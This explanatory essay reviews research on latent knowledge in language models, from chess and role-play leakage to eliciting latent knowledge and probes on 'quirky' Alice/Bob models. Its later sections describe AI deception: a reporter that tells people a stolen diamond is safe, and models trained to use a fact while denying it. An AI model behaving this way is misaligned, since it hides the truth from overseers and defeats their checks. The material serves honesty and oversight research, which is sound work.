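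Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, and then a vote may fail. But a predictor can also learn who tends to write about what. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about cryptography, and the reverse is true of a cryptographer. Both score 50 per cent on an exam split equally between the two subjects. If each writes 90 per cent of the texts on their own subject, a perfect predictor that samples at a temperature of 1 scores 90 per cent. Proposition 1 doesn't apply, because it assumes that both are equally likely to answer every question. In the experiments, models became almost perfect even when each expert knew just 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

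Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, but saying where the company's founder was born requires both facts. A Llama model with one billion parameters answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for guessing based on which answers were common. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 per cent right. A vote among the experts can't explain this, because no expert had both facts.

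### A dial for skill

To predict a player's next move, it helps to know how good the player is. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether a language model's activations encode skill when it is trained only on moves. He trained two small models, with 25 and 50 million parameters, on 16 million Lichess games without the players' ratings. A probe on the larger model's activations between turns 25 and 35 distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe on an untrained model was 69.3 per cent accurate. Other probes identified what was on each square of the board with 99.6 per cent accuracy.

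Karvonen then tested whether the model uses its estimate of skill. He averaged the model's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference. He added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest level. Some games started from the normal position, and others from a board after 20 random moves. The table gives the percentage of points won, with a draw counting as half a win.

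| Model and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 50 million parameters, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 25 million parameters, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

A plausible explanation for the large gain after random moves is that a game opening with 20 of them looks like one between beginners, so a good predictor would predict more bad moves. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4 per cent of such games as played by weak players. Adding skill made the model continue as if the players were better, and its score rose to 2.6 times the original. This is a clear case of surfacing because the model could already play better than the character it was predicting.

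When games began from the normal position, the model had little unused ability to bring out. Karvonen suggests that the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above the model's own ability, so asking it to play like a stronger player could hardly help. This suggests another reason why the third model in the *Transcendence* experiment failed. Karvonen's larger model had the same number of parameters and also read games character by character. It learned from stronger players, yet in an earlier test it scored only 64 per cent against the same level of Stockfish, which he rates at about 1300. That score corresponds to a rating of about 1400 for the model. The two studies measure ratings differently, but models of this size may be unable to play much better than 1500, however varied their training games are.

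### A better player or the best move

Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the move that players are most likely to choose, and adding skill makes it favor the move that stronger players would choose. Neither method directly selects the best move, so if all the players in the training games misjudge a position in the same way, both should repeat their mistake. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues likewise say that their own result removes errors but gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

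Most positions after the opening are new, so a model can't predict a move just by counting what earlier players chose. It has to judge what people would do from other positions, and for this it needs some facts about chess. Monroe and colleagues found features in Maia-3's activations that respond to forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and to pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. A player who blunders has often overlooked such a threat. Detecting a fork would help the model predict both the players who see it and those who miss it. But Monroe and colleagues identified these features from the positions where they were most active, and did not test whether the features stay active when the model predicts that the player will miss the threat.

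Allie is better evidence that a model can hold more knowledge of chess than its most likely move shows. It also learned to estimate who would win from each position, using only the results of human games. Its estimates predicted those results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations did, although Allie was also given the players' ratings. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues used these estimates to search through possible continuations, about 50 per move on average, with more in positions where Allie predicted that a person would think for longer. Against players rated about 2500, Allie performed at 2260 when it simply played its most likely move and at 2528 with the search, which put it level with the strong players it was imitating but not clearly above them. The search used no knowledge from a chess engine. It combined Allie's predictions of human moves with its estimates of who would win from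 the resulting positions, and found good moves that the predictions alone had ranked too low.

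## People and models that pretend not to know

Allie's search found good moves that its predictions had ranked too low. An actor playing an ignorant character has the opposite task of keeping what he knows from affecting what he says. People attempt the same thing when they try to look surprised at their own surprise party, which they already knew about.

If the performance is perfect, knowing the secret is worth 0 bits to anyone predicting the performer's next move.

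### Battleship with the ships in view

Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026), in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, tested how close people come to this. In their version of Battleship, 500 players looked for three ships in a grid of 25 squares. In Hangman, another 501 players guessed the letters of a hidden word, given its length and a category such as fruit. Each person played five normal games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen. In those games, the researchers promised a bonus to players whose choices and timing resembled those of people who couldn't see the solution, but actually gave it to players whose games fooled other participants.

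In Battleship, the pretenders took 15.83 clicks on average, compared with 16.05 in normal games. In Hangman they guessed slightly too many wrong letters, 2.8 per game instead of 1.9, but they made more mistakes on the words that were harder to guess (a correlation of 0.97). Their wrong guesses tended to be sensible for someone who didn't know the answer. Like normal players, they slowed down after a successful guess, and they took longest when someone without the solution would have been moderately uncertain.

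The participants then watched replays of other people's games and tried to spot the pretenders. They were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simple classifier was right 72 per cent of the time in Battleship and 60 per cent in Hangman, using only a player's typical speed, the quality of their guesses and how many of those guesses were irrational.

The analysis found that pretenders overacted. Normal Battleship players clicked about 0.1 seconds faster when they hit a ship than when they missed. For pretenders, the difference was about 0.3 seconds. Pretenders' games were also more alike than normal games. Their number of misses varied less, and in Hangman they tended to open with the same letter whatever the category. Mazor and colleagues conclude that pretenders act out a simplified idea of how they would play if they didn't know the solution. If they were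 instead trying to ignore the solution and sometimes failing, their games should have varied more than normal ones.

In one test, though, knowing the secret word affected the guesses. Players had to continue a half-finished game in which the hidden fruit appeared as ?A?A?A. Among normal players, 90 per cent guessed B or N, presumably because they thought of a banana. So did 78 per cent of pretenders who knew that the word was BANANA, but only 29 per cent of those who knew that it was PAPAYA. Many in the last group realised that papaya would be hard to guess and avoided P, but did not realise that they would have thought of a banana if they hadn't known the answer. If the two words are equally likely, knowing which one a pretender has seen lowers the log loss when predicting whether they guess B or N by about 0.18 bits, compared with zero for normal players, who haven't seen the word.

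### Harry Potter's future wife

A language model that plays a character often has the same problem, because it was trained on the whole book. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, with each question set at a fixed point in the story. If Harry Potter is asked in his first year at school who his wife is, for example, he should have no idea.

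The instructions told the models not to mention anything later than the chosen moment. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o followed this instruction for only 46 per cent of those about the future, and it scored 74 per cent on those about past events that the character had not attended. Ahn and colleagues then had the model first work out where in the books the event happens and whether the character was there, and gave it a hint based on its answers before it replied in character. GPT-4o's score on the future rose to 94.5 per cent. It therefore had the knowledge to tell that an event lay in the future, but usually failed to apply it in character without the hints. Because the model sometimes placed an event wrongly, the hints also lowered its score on events that the character had witnessed, from 90 to 83 per cent.

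*Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tests 21 models playing nine famous characters by asking them questions that contain errors. Its benchmark, RoleKE-Bench, starts from 495 true statements about the characters' lives and falsifies each in two ways. For example, Isaac Newton took his degree at Cambridge in 1665. One question gives the year as 1663, which Newton should correct. Another replaces Cambridge with Tsinghua, a modern Chinese university, which should baffle him.

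The best score on the baffling questions was 64.98 per cent, from Meta's LLaMA3-70b. GPT-4o scored 52 per cent on these and 44 per cent on the questions with a correctable mistake. Only the baffling questions test whether a model can pretend not to know, since the others test whether it notices a mistake about something the character knows. In a typical leak, GPT-3.5 as Newton denied sharing the credit for calculus with Marie Curie, but then praised her work in physics and chemistry. Zhang, Nie and their co-authors marked strictly, however. When a model playing Martin Luther King Jr. replied that he was not the son of the creator of the Python programming language, they marked it as a failure because King should have been puzzled by the name. That answer only repeats information from the question, so the scores may exaggerate how much the models leaked.

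### Models of 2026

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a model knows a character's limits and whether it keeps to them. While a model played one of 40 characters, they asked whether the character knew of a person or thing from outside the character's time or world. The right answer was always no. In a separate conversation, they asked for a fact about the same person or thing and offered four possible answers plus the option "I cannot answer that question".

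OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 86.9 per cent of the first kind of question correctly, but declined to answer only 45.2 per cent of the second. For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figures were 94.0 and 64.4 per cent. To check that the models weren't guessing, Han and colleagues took cases where a model had denied the character's knowledge and then picked the correct fact, and asked again with the model playing the person in question. GPT-5.5 was right in 510 of 519 cases.

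A model that refused every question would get full marks on this test. *Staying In Character*, a benchmark from June 2026, avoids the problem by mixing 1,944 questions that a novel's character could not answer at that point in the story with 2,442 that the character could answer.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) also tests both and covers some of the newest models. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks what they said. The prompt contains the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character speaks. Each scene has a twin in which only the object and the place differ. Zhang counts how often the replies mention their own scene's secret and subtracts how often they mention the twin's, to correct for lucky guesses. A perfect pretender would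 score 0, and a character who always gave the secret away would score 100.

Eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 66.7 on foreign speech and 72.2 on English speech that the prompt marked as inaudible. Most of them answered correctly when Zhang asked, outside the role-play, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. One character said, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying", and then mentioned the parking lot.

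Most of the leading commercial models did far better. The table gives their scores and those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. The last column gives the percentage of replies that used the information when the character could understand it.

| Model | Foreign speech | Inaudible speech | Speech the character understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
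| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 93.8% |

So a model can understand a secret and keep it out of a character's speech, at least in short scenes with one hidden fact. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the lowest reasoning setting here, and its score on foreign speech fell to 3.0 when Zhang raised the setting to high. Extra reasoning helped few of the open-weight models.

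Some of this success depended on details that should not matter. In a second, plainer prompt format, the open-weight Gemma-4-31B never revealed inaudible speech when asked what was said. When Zhang changed only the layout of the data describing the scene, its score rose from 0 to 62. Changing only the character's description raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 9 to 68. Changing four features of the prompt at once raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0 to 21 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13, while the other four commercial models stayed at 1 or below.

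The secrets affected what characters did as well as what they said. Zhang had characters in four open-weight models choose between two places to search. Switching the hidden fact from one place to the other made them 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to search the new place.

### Where the leaks might come from

Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things that the characters failed to notice. Zhang suggests that models have learned to continue scenes they can see in full, and tested this by asking them to write the character's line as the scene's author. They leaked only about 6 points less than when they played the character. The small difference fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it, since some other fault could affect both tasks about equally.

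Fiction may also teach a predictor to let one character's secrets affect what another character says. Suppose Alice decides to bake a cake, and Bob silently regrets the omelette he had for breakfast. When Alice opens the fridge, a reader expects her to find no eggs, because a writer probably wouldn't mention the omelette otherwise. Bob's private thought helps predict Alice's next words, just as the truth about Laius helped predict Oedipus's. In a real kitchen, Alice would find out about the eggs only by looking, but a model that has learned from stories may not distinguish the two cases.

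Training a predictor to be an assistant may also make this worse. When someone asks an ordinary person an obscure question, the best prediction of the reply is often "I don't know". If training penalises that reply and rewards the correct answer, the model has to treat the speaker as someone who knew the answer. Enough of this training could teach the model that any fact it has is available to whoever is speaking, making it worse at predicting what a character can know.

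The argument rests on invented examples, and no experiment tests it directly. Developers also now train models to admit ignorance, as Meta did with Llama 3, and current models do so more readily than the argument would suggest. The role-play results support only part of the argument. Models usually state a character's limits correctly when asked, so they seem to know those limits but often fail to apply them. A trained reluctance to leave a question unanswered could explain why GPT-5.5 so often chose a fact over the option to decline. It explains the search results less well, because choosing a place to search doesn't require anyone to admit ignorance. A better test would compare the same model before and after assistant training, which none of these role-play studies did.

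### Leaving the knowledge out

Zhang found a remedy that doesn't require the model to pretend. Before the model saw a scene, the program replaced everything the character couldn't perceive with what they could observe, such as Alex putting something away. The open-weight models' average score across hidden actions, private messages, and speech the character couldn't hear or understand fell from 60.7 to zero, and the characters still reported what they could know.

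This only works for secrets in the prompt. If a model learned a fact in training, editing the prompt won't remove it, so several groups have trained models from scratch on text written before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX*, a 2026 paper on models of Polish from before 1918, describes some of these models. Ranke-4B, built in Zurich, is a set of models with four billion parameters and cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on English text from before 1913. Others have a new cutoff each year for testing forecasts, because a model that has read about a stock market crash can't give a fair test of whether anyone could have predicted it.

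The Zurich team that built Ranke-4B argues that a modern model playing someone from 1913 has the problem of hindsight, because its training text covers what happened later. Their 1913 model doesn't have to hide the First World War, because the war isn't in its training text. They say a user's questions can therefore surprise it in a way that they can't surprise a modern model. In Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the team says one aim of such models is to reconstruct what people in the past believed.

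Talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), its makers are Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, and the text includes newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a second model on modern text, with the same design and amount of computation, so researchers can see what difference the old text makes. The programmer Simon Willison reports that they hope to find out whether such models can come up with inventions made after their cutoff. One proposed test is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

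All this depends on keeping later text out of the training data. A scanned book from 1905 might have a modern preface, or a library might have recorded the wrong date. One check is to measure the model's log loss on text from before and after the cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913*, the 2026 paper on TypewriterLM, reports that the model's loss rises 30 per cent, from 1.235 to 1.604 bits per byte (a byte is roughly one character of English). Talkie's rises 41 per cent. A large increase suggests that the model was trained on little text from the later period, but some of the increase may come from changes in vocabulary and style. The figure is also an average over a lot of text, so a few stray pages of later text in the training data would barely change it.

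The makers of talkie and TypewriterLM therefore also measure how surprising short descriptions of dated events are to their models, and compare the results with a modern model's. If an event is hard to predict only because its description is unusual, it should be surprising to the modern model too. *Lüshi-1840*, a paper from October 2026 on a classical Chinese model, uses annals that were all compiled after the model's cutoff but describe events from before and after it. A jump in surprise at the cutoff is therefore less likely to come from a change in style.

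Developers can also introduce later knowledge when they turn such a model into a chatbot. Talkie's makers took example questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, they then trained the chatbot further with another language model judging its replies. If the judge was a modern model, its preferences may have influenced how talkie answers, even if it gave talkie no information about anything after 1930.

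A dated model is ignorant only of what came after its cutoff. It has still read far more than almost anyone alive at the time, so it would have to pretend not to know things when playing a farmer of 1913 who had never heard of radium. If it played Charles Darwin, who died in 1882, it would have to hide three decades of later biology.

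## Bob, a character trained to give wrong answers

If a model plays Darwin perfectly, its replies show none of the later biology it has learned. To find that knowledge, a researcher has to look inside the model or question it in some other way. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, described a general form of this problem and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

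### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. A predictor works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows a diamond and looks just as good as if the real one were safe.

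Christiano and his co-authors argue that the predictor must have detected the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted the video. This is the same argument as the one about mistaken characters, with a camera in place of the character. The argument works only if some thefts leave an empty pedestal on the screen and others don't, because the predictor then has to tell them apart.

Suppose the developers add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on simple scenes, where people are sure of the answer. The reporter might become what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which translates what the predictor has worked out into human terms. Or it might become what they call a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the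 video.

People are right about the simple scenes, so both reporters give the same answers in training and have the same loss. Their answers differ when a theft is too clever for people to notice. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

A human simulator predicts a mistaken character, the person who labels the videos. If that person makes systematic errors even in the simple scenes, the human simulator will predict the labels better than the direct translator, and training will favour it.

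Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent honest if it reports its own best guess about the truth. In one example, an agent learns to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. An agent that judges the code and an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict do equally well in training, but give different answers about code whose flaws the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favour any agent over an equally capable one, it can't guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect labels. If the labels contain mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will reproduce the labeller's verdicts.

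The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often training would produce the dishonest agent. It also leaves open methods that use the agent's activations as well as its answers. A linear probe is a very simple reporter of this sort. Its output is only a weighted sum of activations, so it can't derive what a person would believe, but it might detect that belief if the model has already computed it.

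### Ninety-six models with a quirk

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models to test whether probes find the truth or a character's answer. They started with eight language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and wrote 12 sets of two-answer questions. They fine-tuned each model separately on each set, which gave 96 models.

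Each prompt contains a name, and the model learns to answer correctly if the name is Alice and to follow a particular wrong rule if it is Bob. When asked about capitals, Bob calls a city the capital of its region if it has the most people. When asked about authors, he accepts any answer with the right first name.

The researchers trained their probes only on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. In the hardest version, they trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Difficulty depended on the size of the numbers for arithmetic and on population for questions about cities, since models tend to know less about small places. This imitates the situation in the vault, where people can check only the easy answers and the model may be wrong about the rest.

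To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues needed to know how badly and how well it could have done. Their floor is the AUROC, measured against the correct answers, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. Their ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict the correct answers on Alice's prompts. The performance gap recovered is then

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

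A probe that tracks Bob's answers scores about 0 on this measure, and one that tracks the truth as well as possible scores about 1. In the hardest version, the average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling was 0.87. The best kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75 per cent of the gap (calculated from unrounded figures). It recovered 89 per cent when the name changed but the difficulty didn't.

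(These averages hide some sets of questions for which the measure is useless. The models had trouble learning Bob's errors about capitals, so the floor there was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93. With so small a gap, a slight change in AUROC produces absurd percentages, and for that reason the researchers averaged the AUROCs before computing the ratio.)

The remaining quarter of the gap could exist because Bob's prompts contain less of the truth, or because probes trained on Alice miss some of it. To find out which, Mallen and colleagues trained another probe on Bob's own prompts, with the correct answers as labels. On hard questions outside its training data, this probe had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's prompts. Nearly all of the truth that a linear probe could find when the model answered as Alice was therefore still there when it answered as Bob, and most of the remaining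 quarter arose because the probes trained on Alice failed to extract it.

### Two of Bob's errors

Bob's rules differ in whether he needs the right answer to follow them. The table shows five of these rules and the percentage of the gap that the best kind of probe recovered for each.

| Task | What Bob's answer depends on | Does his rule use the right answer? | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
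|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Whether it is in the Eastern Hemisphere | No | 91% | 92% |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains a word from a list of positive words | No | 92% | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a negation word | No | 98% | 86% |
| Is this sum right? | Whether the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one | Yes | 92% | 81% |
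| Is this subtraction right? | Whether the result is the true difference with its first digit raised by one | Yes | 94% | 49% |

Bob rejects 665, the correct answer to 412 + 253, and accepts 765. To predict him, a model has to add the numbers and then change the first digit. It could do this without checking whether the stated result is the true sum, which is what the probe detects.

In the inference task, the model sees a pair of sentences such as "A man is playing the guitar" and "A man is asleep". These contradict each other, but Bob only looks for words like "not" and "nobody" in the second sentence. Once a predictor has read that sentence, knowing whether the two really contradict each other adds 0 bits of information about his answer. Yet the probes recovered slightly more of the gap in this task than in the addition task. A model can therefore represent the truth even when it doesn't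 help predict the character the model is playing.

The word order in the prompts makes this result more convincing. In the addition prompts, the name comes last, so the model has to process the whole sum before the prompt shows whether Alice or Bob is answering. In the inference prompts, the name comes first. The model could in principle have ignored the meaning of the sentences after "Bob", but the truth was still in its activations just before it answered.

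This doesn't show that predicting Bob taught the model the truth or preserved it. Every model also had to answer correctly for Alice, and it may be simpler for a network to compute the right answer every time than to switch the computation off for one speaker. Joshi and his co-authors found something similar in their artificial arithmetic, where the model computed both answers before picking one. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune a model only on Bob's answers and see whether it gradually loses the correct answers to the same questions.

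Mallen and colleagues also trained probes to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, then tested them on Alice's. The probes still predicted Bob's answers, even though the model was giving the correct ones. So the model seems to represent both characters' answers whichever character is in the prompt, which was one of three possibilities the researchers had listed beforehand. The second was that the model represents each character's knowledge only when that character appears, in which case no probe could have found the correct answers on Bob's prompts. The third was that a model always represents the truth, or the beliefs of some typical speaker, and adjusts its output to suit the character.

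### The truth or the next answer

On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. A probe trained on these prompts could learn to detect either, because both fit its training examples equally well. Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals has the same ambiguity, which is why a probe trained on conversations with allies could give almost entirely reversed results on conversations with rivals.

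What a probe learns depends partly on its layer. In the middle layers, Mallen's probes usually still tracked the truth when the name changed to Bob. In later layers, they sometimes tracked the model's upcoming answer instead. Jayabahu found the same pattern. The probes that failed at the last layer had ranked the true values perfectly at earlier layers.

Someone who can check only Alice's answers can't pick the best layer by testing on Bob. Mallen and colleagues therefore used a rule that requires only Alice's answers. They found the probe's highest AUROC on her questions in any layer, then chose the earliest layer where its advantage over guessing was at least 95 per cent as large. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so if the highest is 0.90, they would choose the first layer that reaches 0.88.

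Jayabahu also tried a version of the game in which the prompt doesn't state the secret value, so the model has to work it out, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals couldn't detect the value in the first 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B, but they ranked the values perfectly in deeper layers. When the prompt stated the value, probes could detect it by the fourth layer. The delay suggests that the probes were detecting something the model had computed rather than copied from the prompt. This version is closer to Bob's case, where the prompt never gives the correct answer, although the model didn't lie to rivals consistently in it.

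A researcher who can read the truth from a model can't necessarily make the model state it. In the original game, Jayabahu took the direction that best revealed the true value and added it to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals. At most 2 in 1,000 of the model's answers became truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

A less ambitious approach is to detect that something is wrong without finding the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the usual pattern of their probes' scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question's scores departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, averaged over tasks. A follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), tested many more detectors of this sort on models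 of the same kind. Some worked very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

### How far Bob resembles other characters

Bob is an easy case in several ways. The researchers mostly used light fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. When they adjusted all of the parameters instead, the best kind of probe recovered 69 per cent of the gap in the hardest version, compared with 76 per cent for light fine-tuning on the same models. Either way, the models had learned about cities, reviews and arithmetic long before they were trained on Bob's errors, and that short training put little pressure on them to lose that knowledge.

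Probes can't recover knowledge that a model doesn't contain. In one set of questions, the model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Even the ceiling was only 0.60 on the hard questions in this set, so the models contained little knowledge beyond Bob's. A model trained from scratch on data full of wrong answers like Bob's might never learn the truth.

The experiment also had only two characters, one truthful and one wrong, while a model trained on the internet has to predict millions. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that such a model keeps, say, Jennifer Aniston's beliefs in a form that can be read out in most contexts. The truth might be an exception, since so many speakers' words depend on it, but an experiment with two characters can't test this.

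The hardest version also assumes that the model answers truthfully when people can check the answer, and answers as Bob only when they can't. A model might instead use a single method that never tracked the truth but happens to agree with it on every question people can check. A probe trained on those questions could then learn to report that method's output.

### Looking for the truth without labels

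In the vault, people don't know the right answers to the questions that matter most. Some researchers have therefore tried to find the truth in a model's activations without using any labels. Collin Burns and others introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and runs it through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training then minimises

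(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement, which would add 0.25 to the total. Burns and his co-authors hoped that few features of the activations other than the truth would satisfy both conditions.

Mallen and colleagues tested this method and a simpler one that finds the direction along which the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations varies most across questions. The table compares both methods with probes trained on correct labels.

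| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard | All questions to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 89% | 75% | – |
| Difference between averages, with labels | 85% | 72% | – |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Direction of greatest difference | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The last column shows the methods used as intended, trained on every question, including those nobody can check. (The researchers did use Alice's answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true".) Scores fell sharply, even though being able to train on the extra questions should have been the advantage of needing no labels. A likely reason is that Alice's easy questions come with only one consistent set of answers, while the full collection also contains Bob's, which are just as consistent.

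Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency can't identify the truth. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing the word "banana", let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. A probe that sets p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0. The proof shows that such probes would be optimal, but it doesn't show that training finds them or that a linear probe could represent them.

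They therefore ran experiments using film reviews and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the methods stopped distinguishing good reviews from bad ones. Many of the probes instead distinguished prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

They then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character, also called Alice but unrelated to Mallen's. The prompt described her as an expert everyone agrees with, then gave her randomly chosen verdict on the review. The probes predicted her opinion but not whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not have detected an opinion, since they could have succeeded by detecting whether the last word of the prompt matched the word in Alice's verdict.

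Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. The model had to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed that Alice always answers wrongly when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She had not yet given an answer for this text. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The simpler methods mostly still gave the right topic.

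Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations contained the truth each time. The methods without labels failed because the activations also contained other things. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem, because a model that predicts text on the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. If so, the truth becomes harder to pick out without labels as models get better at predicting mistaken characters, since they then represent more sets of beliefs that are each as consistent as the truth.

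### Newer attempts

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with more methods and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one of the solutions at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. When the task was to judge whether politicians' claims were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead.

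They also tested a probe trained on correctly labeled, very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it was unreliable too. Mallen's probes had an easier task because they were trained on simpler versions of the test questions. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining labels for easy questions with methods that need no labels, and pooling many probes. Both helped in some cases, but no method did well in all of them.

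*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no probes and instead searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The paper includes a test designed to make the method fail, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects the sun with good poetry. A method without labels can only find distinctions that already stand out to the model, and the truth may not stand out when a character's opinion obscures it.

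Other researchers have tried to make the model report its knowledge in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside the model to reveal what the first leaves out, which serves the same purpose as a probe. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact but deny knowing it. One model, for instance, tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In all of their settings, the most effective techniques involved writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue, much as the words "In fact" brought out the real colour of the painted cup.

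## Darwin in 1882: what a model treats as true while in role

Unlike Bob's errors, which were new to the models that had to learn them, Charles Darwin's appear in the training data of any large language model, which includes his books and those of many people who shared his mistakes. For example, Darwin would probably have accepted that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous ether, as most educated people of his time did. To predict this, a model needs information about what Victorians thought about light. The fact that there is no ether doesn't help with the prediction, because nothing Darwin said depended on it.

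The model has learned from text written after 1882 that there is no ether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model still represents claims like "the ether exists" as false while it plays Darwin in 1882, or whether the role changes more than its words.

### Falsehoods that Darwin accepted or rejected

The experiment used 15 characters. Ten were real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics the character would have known were false, such as invented historical events. A probe that detects only truth should score both sets as false. If playing Darwin changes what a model represents as true, the scores should rise for the falsehoods he believed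 but not for the others.

The simplest way Sturgeon and colleagues created a character was with a system prompt describing his identity, his manner and the limits of his knowledge. They also gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers that left out his name. For light fine-tuning, they trained it on 300 answers in his voice. Their deepest method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer replies that fit the description over the replies it gives out of character, and then trains it on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

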